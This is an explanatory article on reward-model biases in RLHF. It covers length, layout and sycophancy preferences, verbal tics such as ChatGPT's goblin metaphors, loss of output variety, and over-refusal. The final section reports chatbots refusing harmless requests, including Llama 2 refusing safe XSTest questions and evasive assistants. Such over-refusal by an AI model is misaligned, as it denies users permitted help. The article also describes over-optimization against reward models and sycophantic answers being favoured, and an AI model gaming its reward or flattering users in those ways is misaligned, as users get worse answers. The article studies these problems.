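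Data designed to counter style biases hasn't removed them. The Skywork collection already includes OffsetBias, a dataset made for that purpose, yet the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested still showed the preferences above. A model trained by the OffsetBias team scored 50.2% on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, which is about the score expected from guessing, though higher than that of the top-ranked Skywork model.

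Counterfactual pairs, which differ in one chosen feature, target the shortcut more directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues found comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, such as padding, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. The chosen answer was left unchanged and was still labeled the better one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary comparisons from Arena.

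Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points, but it fell by only 3.4 points for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favored either feature too strongly before training, so the training pushed their preference rates below the human rate.

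This overshoot is likely because the added feature appears only in losing answers. The reward model therefore learns to penalize lists, when the aim was only to stop it rewarding them. To make the reward model neutral, a developer should add the feature to the winning answer in an equal number of pairs. The method also assumes that the rewrite changes nothing else, which is hard to guarantee when the feature is length.

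### Separating length from quality

Another approach is to give the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. ODIN, a 2024 design, trains the length output to track length and the quality output to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output before reinforcement learning. This assumes that a reward model can reliably separate length from quality, although both outputs depend on the same text.

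Liu and colleagues tested that assumption on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. If the separation worked, correct answers would get higher correctness scores than wrong ones, whatever their length. This happened only in the safety domain, where the right answer is often a refusal and the wrong one gives dangerous instructions. In mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped. Discarding the verbosity score would still leave a developer with a weak measure of quality, because a separate correctness score doesn't help if the model can't detect the errors.

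### Subtracting the effect afterwards

A developer can also leave the trained reward model alone and adjust its scores. The plainest version is a fixed penalty:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · |y|,

where |y| is the length of the answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses this as a baseline, with α at 0.001 points per character. At six characters a word, the 150 extra words in the worked example would lose 0.9 points, more than their bonus of 0.6. Since reward models use different scales, a penalty that suits one can be far too large for another.

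Locally weighted regression estimates the length penalty from the reward model's scores. The developer scores a large set of answers and computes the typical reward at each length from answers of about that length, giving the most weight to the closest ones. The developer then subtracts from each answer's score the typical reward for its length, which is the predicted length effect. The method assumes that the original reward is the sum of a quality term and a term that depends only on length.

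This works well on the measure it targets. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, and the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, four of the five models now scored longer answers lower, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five still favored longer answers to the same prompt, four of them more strongly than before. Using the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 points for one model.

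Another correction is to find a direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracks an unwanted feature, and remove that direction's contribution to the score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that in one case the rank correlation between length and reward rose from 0.369 to 0.441 after correction, and in three others it didn't change significantly.

A correction can also control length but cause harm elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with RLHF and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

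| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty didn't change accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so a developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have considered it a success. RLHF without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in TriviaQA accuracy. A likely reason for the higher confidence is that the chatbot can reduce the penalty by dropping hedges such as "I'm not certain, but". The experiment used one small model and one reward model, but it is a clear case of a style correction that lowered measured ability.

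In the same work, Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of ways to reduce reward-model bias. In five, real quality fell in at least one setting, including two cases that their own re-tests revealed. Another 12 showed that a trained or selected chatbot improved, but didn't track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a chatbot's quality.

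### Scoring against a rubric

A developer can also have an AI judge score answers against a rubric. For the Linux question, the rubric might include giving a command that works, telling the user how to find the process number, and mentioning `kill -9` as a fallback. Length and layout aren't in the rubric, so in principle they don't affect the score. This assumes that the rubric covers what matters and that the judge applies it without favoring a particular style.

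A rubric that lists points to mention can reward length indirectly, because a longer answer has more chances to mention them. AI judges also have strong style preferences. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, they chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which compares rubric-based judges with other methods on RewardBench 2, sorts the judges' errors by the rubric fault that caused them, with a separate category for errors the rubric did not cause. Developers have to check for both kinds of error.

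Short, relevant criteria can be very effective. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and AI judges could use a written profile of a user to predict which of two answers the user would prefer. When the profile contained only the preferences that mattered for that pair, the best models were right more than 99% of the time. With the full profile, of about 200 statements on the user's values and four on style, none exceeded 75%. The 99% figure is inflated, because the study kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just the relevant preferences. The drop still shows that the models often failed to pick out the relevant preferences from a full profile.

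### When length and layout carry real value

With any of these remedies, removing the whole effect of length or layout also removes part of the signal about quality. Sometimes an answer is longer because it includes a step the user needs, or has a list because the user has to follow the steps in order.

Some evidence suggests that such features contain information about people's choices. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four explicit inputs alongside the text: length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. They measured how well the models told chosen answers from rejected ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten models had scored below 0.74 on text alone, and the extra inputs raised the best result to 0.84. A developer who strips out such features may therefore predict raters' choices less well. The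 result doesn't show that length makes answers better, because the labels include raters' own length bias and the gain comes from all four features together.

A simplified case from Lamparth and colleagues' proofs shows when removing a length bonus helps. Suppose that the reward is the sum of length, expressed confidence and real quality, and that all three vary normally across a chatbot's answers. Compared with training on the full reward, training without the length term changes the results by

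change in average quality = −Cov(length, quality) / β,

change in average confidence = −Cov(length, confidence) / β.

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, and Cov is the covariance in the chatbot's answers before this training, which is positive when two features tend to rise together. Removing the length bonus raises quality if the chatbot's longer answers are usually its worse ones, and lowers quality if they are usually its better ones, even though length itself has no value. If its longer answers sound less sure, removing the bonus makes the chatbot more confident, as in the TriviaQA experiment.

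The same correction can therefore help one chatbot and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers can tell these cases apart, because the outcome depends on which chatbot the developer trains. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 closely predicted how well a reward model could pick the best of 16 answers (a correlation of 0.87). In reinforcement learning, however, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots, and even high-scoring ones did badly if they came from a different model family than the chatbot.

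A team can still choose a sensible amount to subtract by taking two measurements. The first is how much the reward model's score rises with length across ordinary answers to the same prompt. The second is how much the score rises when text with no information is added to an answer. Suppose the score rises by 0.4 points per 100 words across ordinary answers and by 0.3 with padding. Subtracting 0.3 points per 100 words removes the reward for padding and leaves 0.1 for the useful content that longer answers tend to have. An answer with 150 more useful words then keeps an advantage of 0.15 points and wins about 54% of the time, whereas subtracting the full 0.4 would remove its advantage. For layout, the team can score the same content as prose and as a list, and compare the difference with readers' preferences on the same pairs.

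The estimate is only a starting point, and the team should try several values around it on actual chatbots. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models from different families, with either a short run of reinforcement learning or selection of the best of several answers. They advise tracking correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy together, since sycophancy can also be tied to length. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could favor those answers, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the TriviaQA experiment.

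Correcting several biases at once means searching many more combinations of settings. The causally motivated method adjusts selected neurons inside the reward model, and its developers tried seven settings for each of five biases, or 16,807 combinations. A search that large is feasible when each trial only rescores existing answers, but not when each trial requires training a chatbot.

### Users with different tastes

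Even a well-chosen length correction applies the same tradeoff between length and quality to every user. If one user would give up 0.2 points of quality for 100 more words and another would give up the same amount for 100 fewer, their average preference for length is zero. A reward model fitted to both treats length as neutral, which suits neither. The PRISM data suggest that roughly one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, so users like the second are probably not rare.

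Reward models also differ in their initial style biases. Ghate and colleagues found that, without a user profile, most of the six models they tested favored wordy, cold and hard-to-read answers, but Gemini-2.5-Flash favored concise ones. A length penalty designed for models that favor wordiness would strengthen Gemini's bias toward concise answers.

The alternative is to let the preferred style depend on the user or the request. In EVALUESTEER, adding a full user profile raised the best model's accuracy from 42% to about 75%, so reward models can use such information, but they don't weigh it well. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, the models chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points.

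RMGAP shows a similar limit when the request itself states the preference. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate model at comparing two answers, picked the right answer out of four about half the time. It ranked the answers the same way for all three wordings of a request only 58% of the time. A developer can estimate separate corrections for different kinds of request, such as code, essay feedback and condolences, but each correction is still a default that doesn't adjust to the individual request. When a user asks for three sentences, the reward model needs to score the three-sentence answer highest, and current reward models often fail to do this.

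## Optimising the chatbot without breeding verbal habits

No correction removes every stray preference from a reward model. A corrected model may still score answers slightly higher when they contain a particular phrase, and reinforcement learning can turn that small difference into a habit that users notice.

### How a small bonus becomes a habit

At the optimum of RLHF, a reward bonus multiplies an answer's odds by exp(bonus / β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of the reference model's answers, the reward model adds 0.2 points for it, and β is 0.05. If answers with and without the phrase are otherwise equally good, the odds of the phrase appearing rise by a factor of about 55, and it appears in about 36% of the optimised model's answers.

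- The odds of the phrase start at 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.0101.
- The bonus multiplies them by e^(0.2 / 0.05) = e^4, or about 55.
- The new odds are about 0.55, which is a probability of 0.55 / 1.55, or about 36%.

A bonus of 0.2 is easy to miss in the preference data. In the Bradley–Terry model, it means that raters choose the answer with the phrase 55% of the time when everything else is equal. How far the phrase then spreads depends heavily on β:

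| β | Increase in the odds | Share of answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7-fold | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4-fold | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 55-fold | 36% |
| 0.02 | 22,000-fold | 99.6% |

The KL penalty doesn't stop this because the gain in reward is larger than the penalty. Going from 1% to 36% raises the average reward by 0.2 × 0.345, or 0.069 points. The divergence from the reference model is about 0.99, so the penalty is 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.050 points. A developer could raise β, but that also holds back useful changes. At a β of 0.2, if an answer scores 0.2 points more than its rival because it is correct, training multiplies its probability relative to the rival's by only 2.7.

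GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that such narrowing is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so a better algorithm or more computing power would not prevent it. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two answers that were equally likely before training more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the pressure to narrow to the goal of maximizing average reward. The KL penalty opposes that pressure but does not remove it.

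*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's output to a few answers. But the proof guarantees only that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. In the last row of the table, answers without the phrase have a probability of 0.4%, which satisfies the guarantee, although few users would ever see one.

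The penalty also preserves habits that the reference model already has. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If a developer fine-tunes the next model on this one's answers, the next model may initially use the phrase in 36% of its answers, and the same bonus would then raise the share to 97%. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so actual increases may be smaller.

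When a phrase spreads in this way, the reward rises but readers gain nothing, and eventually the repetition makes answers worse. This is a form of over-optimization, or training so hard on a reward model's score that real quality stops improving or declines. Lambert considers over-optimization unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward model only approximates what people want. The textbook describes a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a chatbot against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the chatbot's score from that reward model no longer raised its score from the other.

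### When the habit is length

Length is the most thoroughly studied of these habits. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied RLHF to 7-billion-parameter Llama models using three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack contains votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains AI-written conversations with automatically generated preferences.

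To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so 2% of the gain came from anything other than length. That estimate is rough because answers from before and after training rarely had similar lengths. In a run with a higher KL penalty, where lengths overlapped more, the figure was 15%.

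They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored each answer only on how close its length was to a target somewhat above the starting average. Simulated raters built on OpenAI models compared the resulting chatbots with the fine-tuned models they started from.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after standard RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, standard RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward |
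|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that ignored content thus did about as well as one learned from preferences. The simulated raters' bias towards length can't fully explain this. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned WebGPT model, the answers were longer than those from length-only training (141 tokens, compared with 118) but won only 48% of the time. Removing the KL penalty from length-only training also lowered its win rate, to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the chatbot had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

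Later work makes it hard to treat these results as a general rule. The WebGPT reward model agreed with held-out human choices only 61.5% of the time, so it had learned little besides length that training could improve. In PRISM-X, three years later, length explained nearly all of the pooled model's advantage in opening choices but less than half of its advantage in ratings. Chang and colleagues raised their win rates while penalising overlong answers. Developers can now also use length-controlled scoring, which adjusts an AI judge's comparisons for length. They know to measure length, but they may not think to check whether a chatbot overuses a particular word.

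### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case in ChatGPT, whose metaphors increasingly featured goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The company first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time. It has not published the absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare after the increase.

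The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that most mentions of "goblin" came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which partly explained the difference. But the mentions were also becoming more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training for the personality was amplifying them.

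Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The developers had wanted to encourage playfulness and had not meant to reward these words.

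This did not explain why goblins appeared in conversations without the Nerdy prompt, since OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present. Staff tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to conversations without the prompt. This is plausible because the same parameters produce the chatbot's answers under every system prompt, so making a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

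Later training data could strengthen the habit. Some playful answers that earned high rewards contained creature words, so the model produced those words more often. Developers then reused some of the model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, which made the words even more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics too, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

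OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the training reward that favored these mentions and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a standing instruction to suppress mentions of creatures, and published a command that removes the instruction for users who like them.

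The audit is good evidence that the Nerdy reward favored these words, though OpenAI did not report how large the bonus was. The explanation for the spread is less certain because OpenAI reported no run that repeated the training without the Nerdy reward, or without the reused outputs, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. GPT-5.5's increase is consistent with the feedback loop, but another reward could also have favored the words.

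### Stock phrases and familiar text

Most verbal habits involve more ordinary words than "goblin". Critics often call these habits "slop", which *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes as phrasing that is orders of magnitude more common in model output than in human text. Slop includes recurring character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied antithesis, the habit of defining a claim by contrast with something it rejects. They found that the phrase "rather than" appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in language processing research papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in those from 2026. They also asked chatbots to write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. For the 2019 titles, GPT-4o used the phrase 0.08 times per 1,000 words,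 and the much newer GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times.

To test whether answers containing "rather than" are preferred, they compared chosen and rejected answers in four public datasets, controlling for length. In the two datasets with human raters, an answer's odds of being chosen were 1.37 and 1.24 times as high if it contained the phrase. The factor was 1.09 in a dataset that GPT-4o had judged and 0.99 in one that GPT-4 had judged. A factor of 1.24 corresponds to a reward bonus of log(1.24), or about 0.22 points, so the bonus of 0.2 in the earlier example is realistic. However, these are correlations. Answers that contain "rather than" may also draw finer distinctions, and raters may have been rewarding those.

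An experiment with reward models comes closer to showing a cause. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from the papers and had four open reward models score three versions of each: as written, with the "rather than" clause deleted, and with that clause replaced by one of the same length that drew no contrast. On average, the original scored 0.83 to 2.46 points higher than the shortened version, depending on the reward model. Adding the neutral clause produced 54–70% of that gain, so most of it came from the extra text. The original still scored 0.26 to 1.13 points higher than the neutral version. Since each sentence had only one neutral replacement, this remaining difference could come from the content of the clause as well as from the contrast.

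Asking a model to be honest also makes it more likely to use "rather than". In one of the preference datasets, the developers had randomly assigned each answer an instruction, such as to be honest or to be helpful. Compared with the helpfulness instruction, the honesty instruction raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and lowered the odds of "not only … but" by 32%. Because the instructions were randomly assigned, we can conclude that they caused these differences. But the result comes from prompting models from 2023, so it can't show what training for honesty would do.

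The most direct test found no effect of preference training. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B write papers from the 2019 titles. The rate of "rather than" was 0.04 per 1,000 words after fine-tuning, 0.09 after preference training and 0.04 in the final model. With 2026 titles, the rate fell from 0.44 to 0.22 and then 0.21. These rates are based on few uses of the phrase, and Tülu 3's own preference data favored it only slightly, by a factor of 1.09. Zamaraeva and colleagues call their evidence indirect and suspect the preference data and training objectives of commercial models, which outsiders can't examine. Researchers have so far shown that some reward models favor the phrase, but not that this preference caused its rise.

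A broader explanation is that raters like familiar text of any kind. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful when a pretrained model considered its wording more probable. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

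r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias and ε(x) is noise. They estimated α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the formula for the best chatbot gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α / β.

Because γ is greater than 1, training shifts probability from rare answers to common ones even when they are equally good. If γ is 3 and one coffee joke is twice as likely as another in the reference model, it becomes eight times (2³) as likely after training. The estimates of α can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Some of the measured bias could also be a reasonable preference, since familiar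 wording may be clearer and a correctness score would miss that.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges, too, favor text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. It also reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text when it acts as a judge.

### Where variety disappears

If preference training alone caused sameness, answers would become more alike mainly at that stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on Olmo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints from each stage. They generated 16 answers per prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

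| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think, which reasons before answering, lost most of its variety when its developers fine-tuned it on examples from two other models. Instruct started from that fine-tuned model, and further fine-tuning on data from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, which left more for preference training to remove. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with checked answers and kept nearly all its variety, even though the developers used no KL penalty. The same kind of training can therefore have very different effects, depending on the data and the earlier training.

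These comparisons don't isolate a single cause because the versions differ in several ways. Results also vary between studies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models could be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and dataset.

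Losing variety doesn't always hurt users, because some of the missing answers were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues found that when they counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on a set of short Python problems, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, Think and Instruct produced the equivalent of about 2.6 distinct stories per 16 attempts, down from 6.9, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. A teacher who asks for 16 stories would therefore get many near-copies, even if each is better than what the pretrained model would write.

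Counting words can miss this kind of sameness, because a model can tell similar stories in different words. Think did this on the story prompts, where its score for variety in vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Stopping early and penalizing length

The simplest control is to stop reinforcement learning before the habit grows too strong. As in the Anthropic experiment, a developer can hold back some preference data, fit a second reward model to it and stop when that model's score levels off. Holding back data leaves less for training the main reward model, and stopping early gives up any later gains in other skills. The method also works poorly against biases that both reward models share. If raters throughout the dataset like "rather than", both scores will keep rising as the phrase spreads, so people still need to compare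 answers from successive checkpoints.

A stronger KL penalty has a similar drawback. When Singhal and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.04 to 0.12, average response length on WebGPT fell from 230 tokens to 120. But across the three datasets, the resulting chatbots won only 43–45% of comparisons with the standard ones. According to Lambert, a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation, but training may need more steps to reach the same point.

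Penalizing length directly was less reliable. On two of the three datasets, training with Singhal and colleagues' penalty failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, and the chatbot won 44% of comparisons with the standard one. Leaving overlong answers out of training succeeded only on WebGPT, where the average fell to 127 tokens and the win rate was 48%, too close to 50% to be a clear loss. The simulated raters may have favored length, so readers might have minded the shorter answers less. But the penalty that lowered TriviaQA accuracy in the previous section shows that penalizing length can also reduce real ability. Correcting the reward model or its data first can work better. On Stack, balancing the preference data by length produced answers averaging 148 tokens that won 57% of comparisons with standard RLHF.

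### Rewarding or requesting variety

Developers can also change the reward so that good answers share the probability more evenly. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a quality threshold and a reference answer z that exceeds it. They then give every other answer y above the threshold the reward

R̄(y) = R(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

With this reward, π_ref(y) · exp(R̄(y) / β) is the same for every good answer, so the best chatbot gives them all equal probability. However, real differences in quality above the threshold no longer affect how likely an answer is. Rare answers also get the largest boost, so a strange answer that the reward model mistakenly puts above the threshold can become much more common.

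In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) avoid rewarding particular answers by training a second model to write a short text for each request that steers the chatbot towards original ideas. The chatbot itself is unchanged. Out of 64 answers per prompt, an average of 22.8 were new, good and distinct from one another, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the chatbot directly to be varied. However, the second model has to write an extra text for every request.

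Asking a chatbot for several answers at once can increase variety without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues ask for five responses with their probabilities, and report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as when they ask for one. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for responses with probabilities worked about as well as asking for a list of answers, or worse. Both methods make the model write several answers when the user may need only one.

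### Auditing words and filtering reused answers

Developers can catch a verbal habit before release by auditing word frequencies. They give the same prompts to two checkpoints, measure the share of answers that contain each word or short phrase, and rank the phrases by how much their odds have risen. If each checkpoint writes 5,000 answers and a phrase appears in 50 from the earlier checkpoint and 100 from the later one, the increase is about four times its standard error. Among 100,000 phrases that common, chance alone would produce only about two increases that large.

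The developer should also run the audit separately for each personality or system prompt, because a habit concentrated in 2.5% of responses, as in the goblin case, barely changes the overall average. For each phrase that has become more common, the developer should compare the rewards for answers with and without it on the same task, as OpenAI did, to find which reward favors it.

Counting words is easy, but someone has to decide which increases are faults. A new model may mention frogs more often because users are asking about frogs. Word counts also miss habits that take many forms. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers based on 2026 titles, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that one form seldom replaced the other within a sentence, but the revised papers still contained plenty of antithesis. An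 AI judge can count antithesis in all its forms, but it costs more and makes errors of its own.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking three broader measures during training: the randomness of responses, the share of word sequences that are unique and the spread of rewards. It treats a simultaneous fall in all three as a sign of collapse. The Olmo 3 results show that wording can become more varied while meaning narrows, so developers should also measure how similar answers are in meaning.

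Filtering the answers that developers reuse as training data breaks the feedback loop, but it shrinks the dataset. Suppose a phrase appears in 36% of 10,000 reused answers and the developer wants to reduce that to 1%. The filter can keep only about 65 of the 3,600 answers with the phrase, so it discards more than a third of the data, including many good answers. Rewriting the affected sentences would preserve the rest of each answer, but the rewriting model may add its own verbal habits. A filter that removes every instance can also make the next model avoid a word where it belongs, for example when a user asks for a story about a goblin. And if answers with the phrase still earn a higher reward, reinforcement learning can make it common again even from a small starting share, so the developer has to correct the reward as well.

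## Deciding when the model answers, qualifies or refuses

Refusing can become a habit, just as using a stock phrase can, but it leaves the user without an answer. Over-refusal means declining or evading a request that the model could have answered safely. With milder caution, such as a disclaimer or a moral preamble, the user still gets the answer but has to read past the added text.

### How a model learns to refuse

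Developers teach a model when to refuse by having raters compare refusals with answers. Raters choose the refusal when a request is harmful, and the helpful answer when a request is harmless but resembles a harmful one. If the dataset has too few of these harmless lookalikes, the model learns to react to a request's wording rather than to whether it is harmful.

Suppose 1,000 comparisons each pair a refusal with a helpful answer, and every prompt contains the word "kill". In 950, the request is harmful and the rater chose the refusal. In the other 50, it is harmless, like the Linux question, and the rater chose the answer. A reward model that used only the word would fit these choices by adding log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9 points, to the score of any refusal of a prompt containing "kill". It would predict 95% of the choices correctly but get every harmless prompt wrong.

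Reinforcement learning then magnifies this bonus. At the optimum with a β of 0.1, a model that had refused the Linux question once in a million tries would refuse it almost every time. With 500 comparisons of each kind, the word alone would bring no bonus, and the reward model would have to learn what separates the two groups, such as whether the target is a person or a program. Each sensitive word needs its own balanced comparisons, so extra harmless prompts about cooking would do little to reduce the bonus attached to "kill".

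The wording of the refusals used in training also matters. A typical refusal contains a statement that the model won't help and a rationale. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that training on the rationale alone reduced false refusals, with no consistent rise in harmful answers on four other safety benchmarks. A plausible reason is that the statement is the same for every request, so a model can learn to produce it whenever a request contains a suspicious word, whereas a rationale has to mention what is wrong with the particular request.

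### From evasive assistants to XSTest

In 2022, Anthropic trained an assistant on separate sets of comparisons, starting with roughly 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic traced this to its crowd workers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts.

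Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The safety score set the reward if Meta had tagged the prompt as potentially unsafe or if the answer's safety score fell below 0.15, so an answer to a tagged prompt earned no reward for being helpful. The helpfulness score set the reward in all other cases.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured the result in *XSTest*. They wrote 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill time at an airport. They added 200 unsafe counterparts, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions. Annotators marked every response as a full refusal, a partial refusal or an answer. The table shows the results for the safe questions.

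| Model | System prompt | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Meta's original | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | None | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | Standard | 6.4% | 2.0% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put violent words in a safe setting such as a sport or a video game. It mostly recognized the setting but refused anyway. Röttger and colleagues call this oversensitivity to particular words lexical overfitting. A low refusal rate isn't enough, however. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions, while Mistral without safety instructions complied with even the most unsafe ones.

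Meta removed Llama 2's system prompt after criticism, which cut full refusals by 24 percentage points without retraining. The remaining refusals came from the model itself and were inconsistent. It would now explain how to build a weapon in Minecraft but declined to help a user beat their partner at checkers.

### Why most refusals can be wrong

Even an accurate chatbot can be wrong in most of its refusals, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It would refuse 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

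- It rightly refuses 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 requests.
- It wrongly refuses 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 requests.
- Of its 10,940 refusals, 9,990, or 91%, hit harmless requests.

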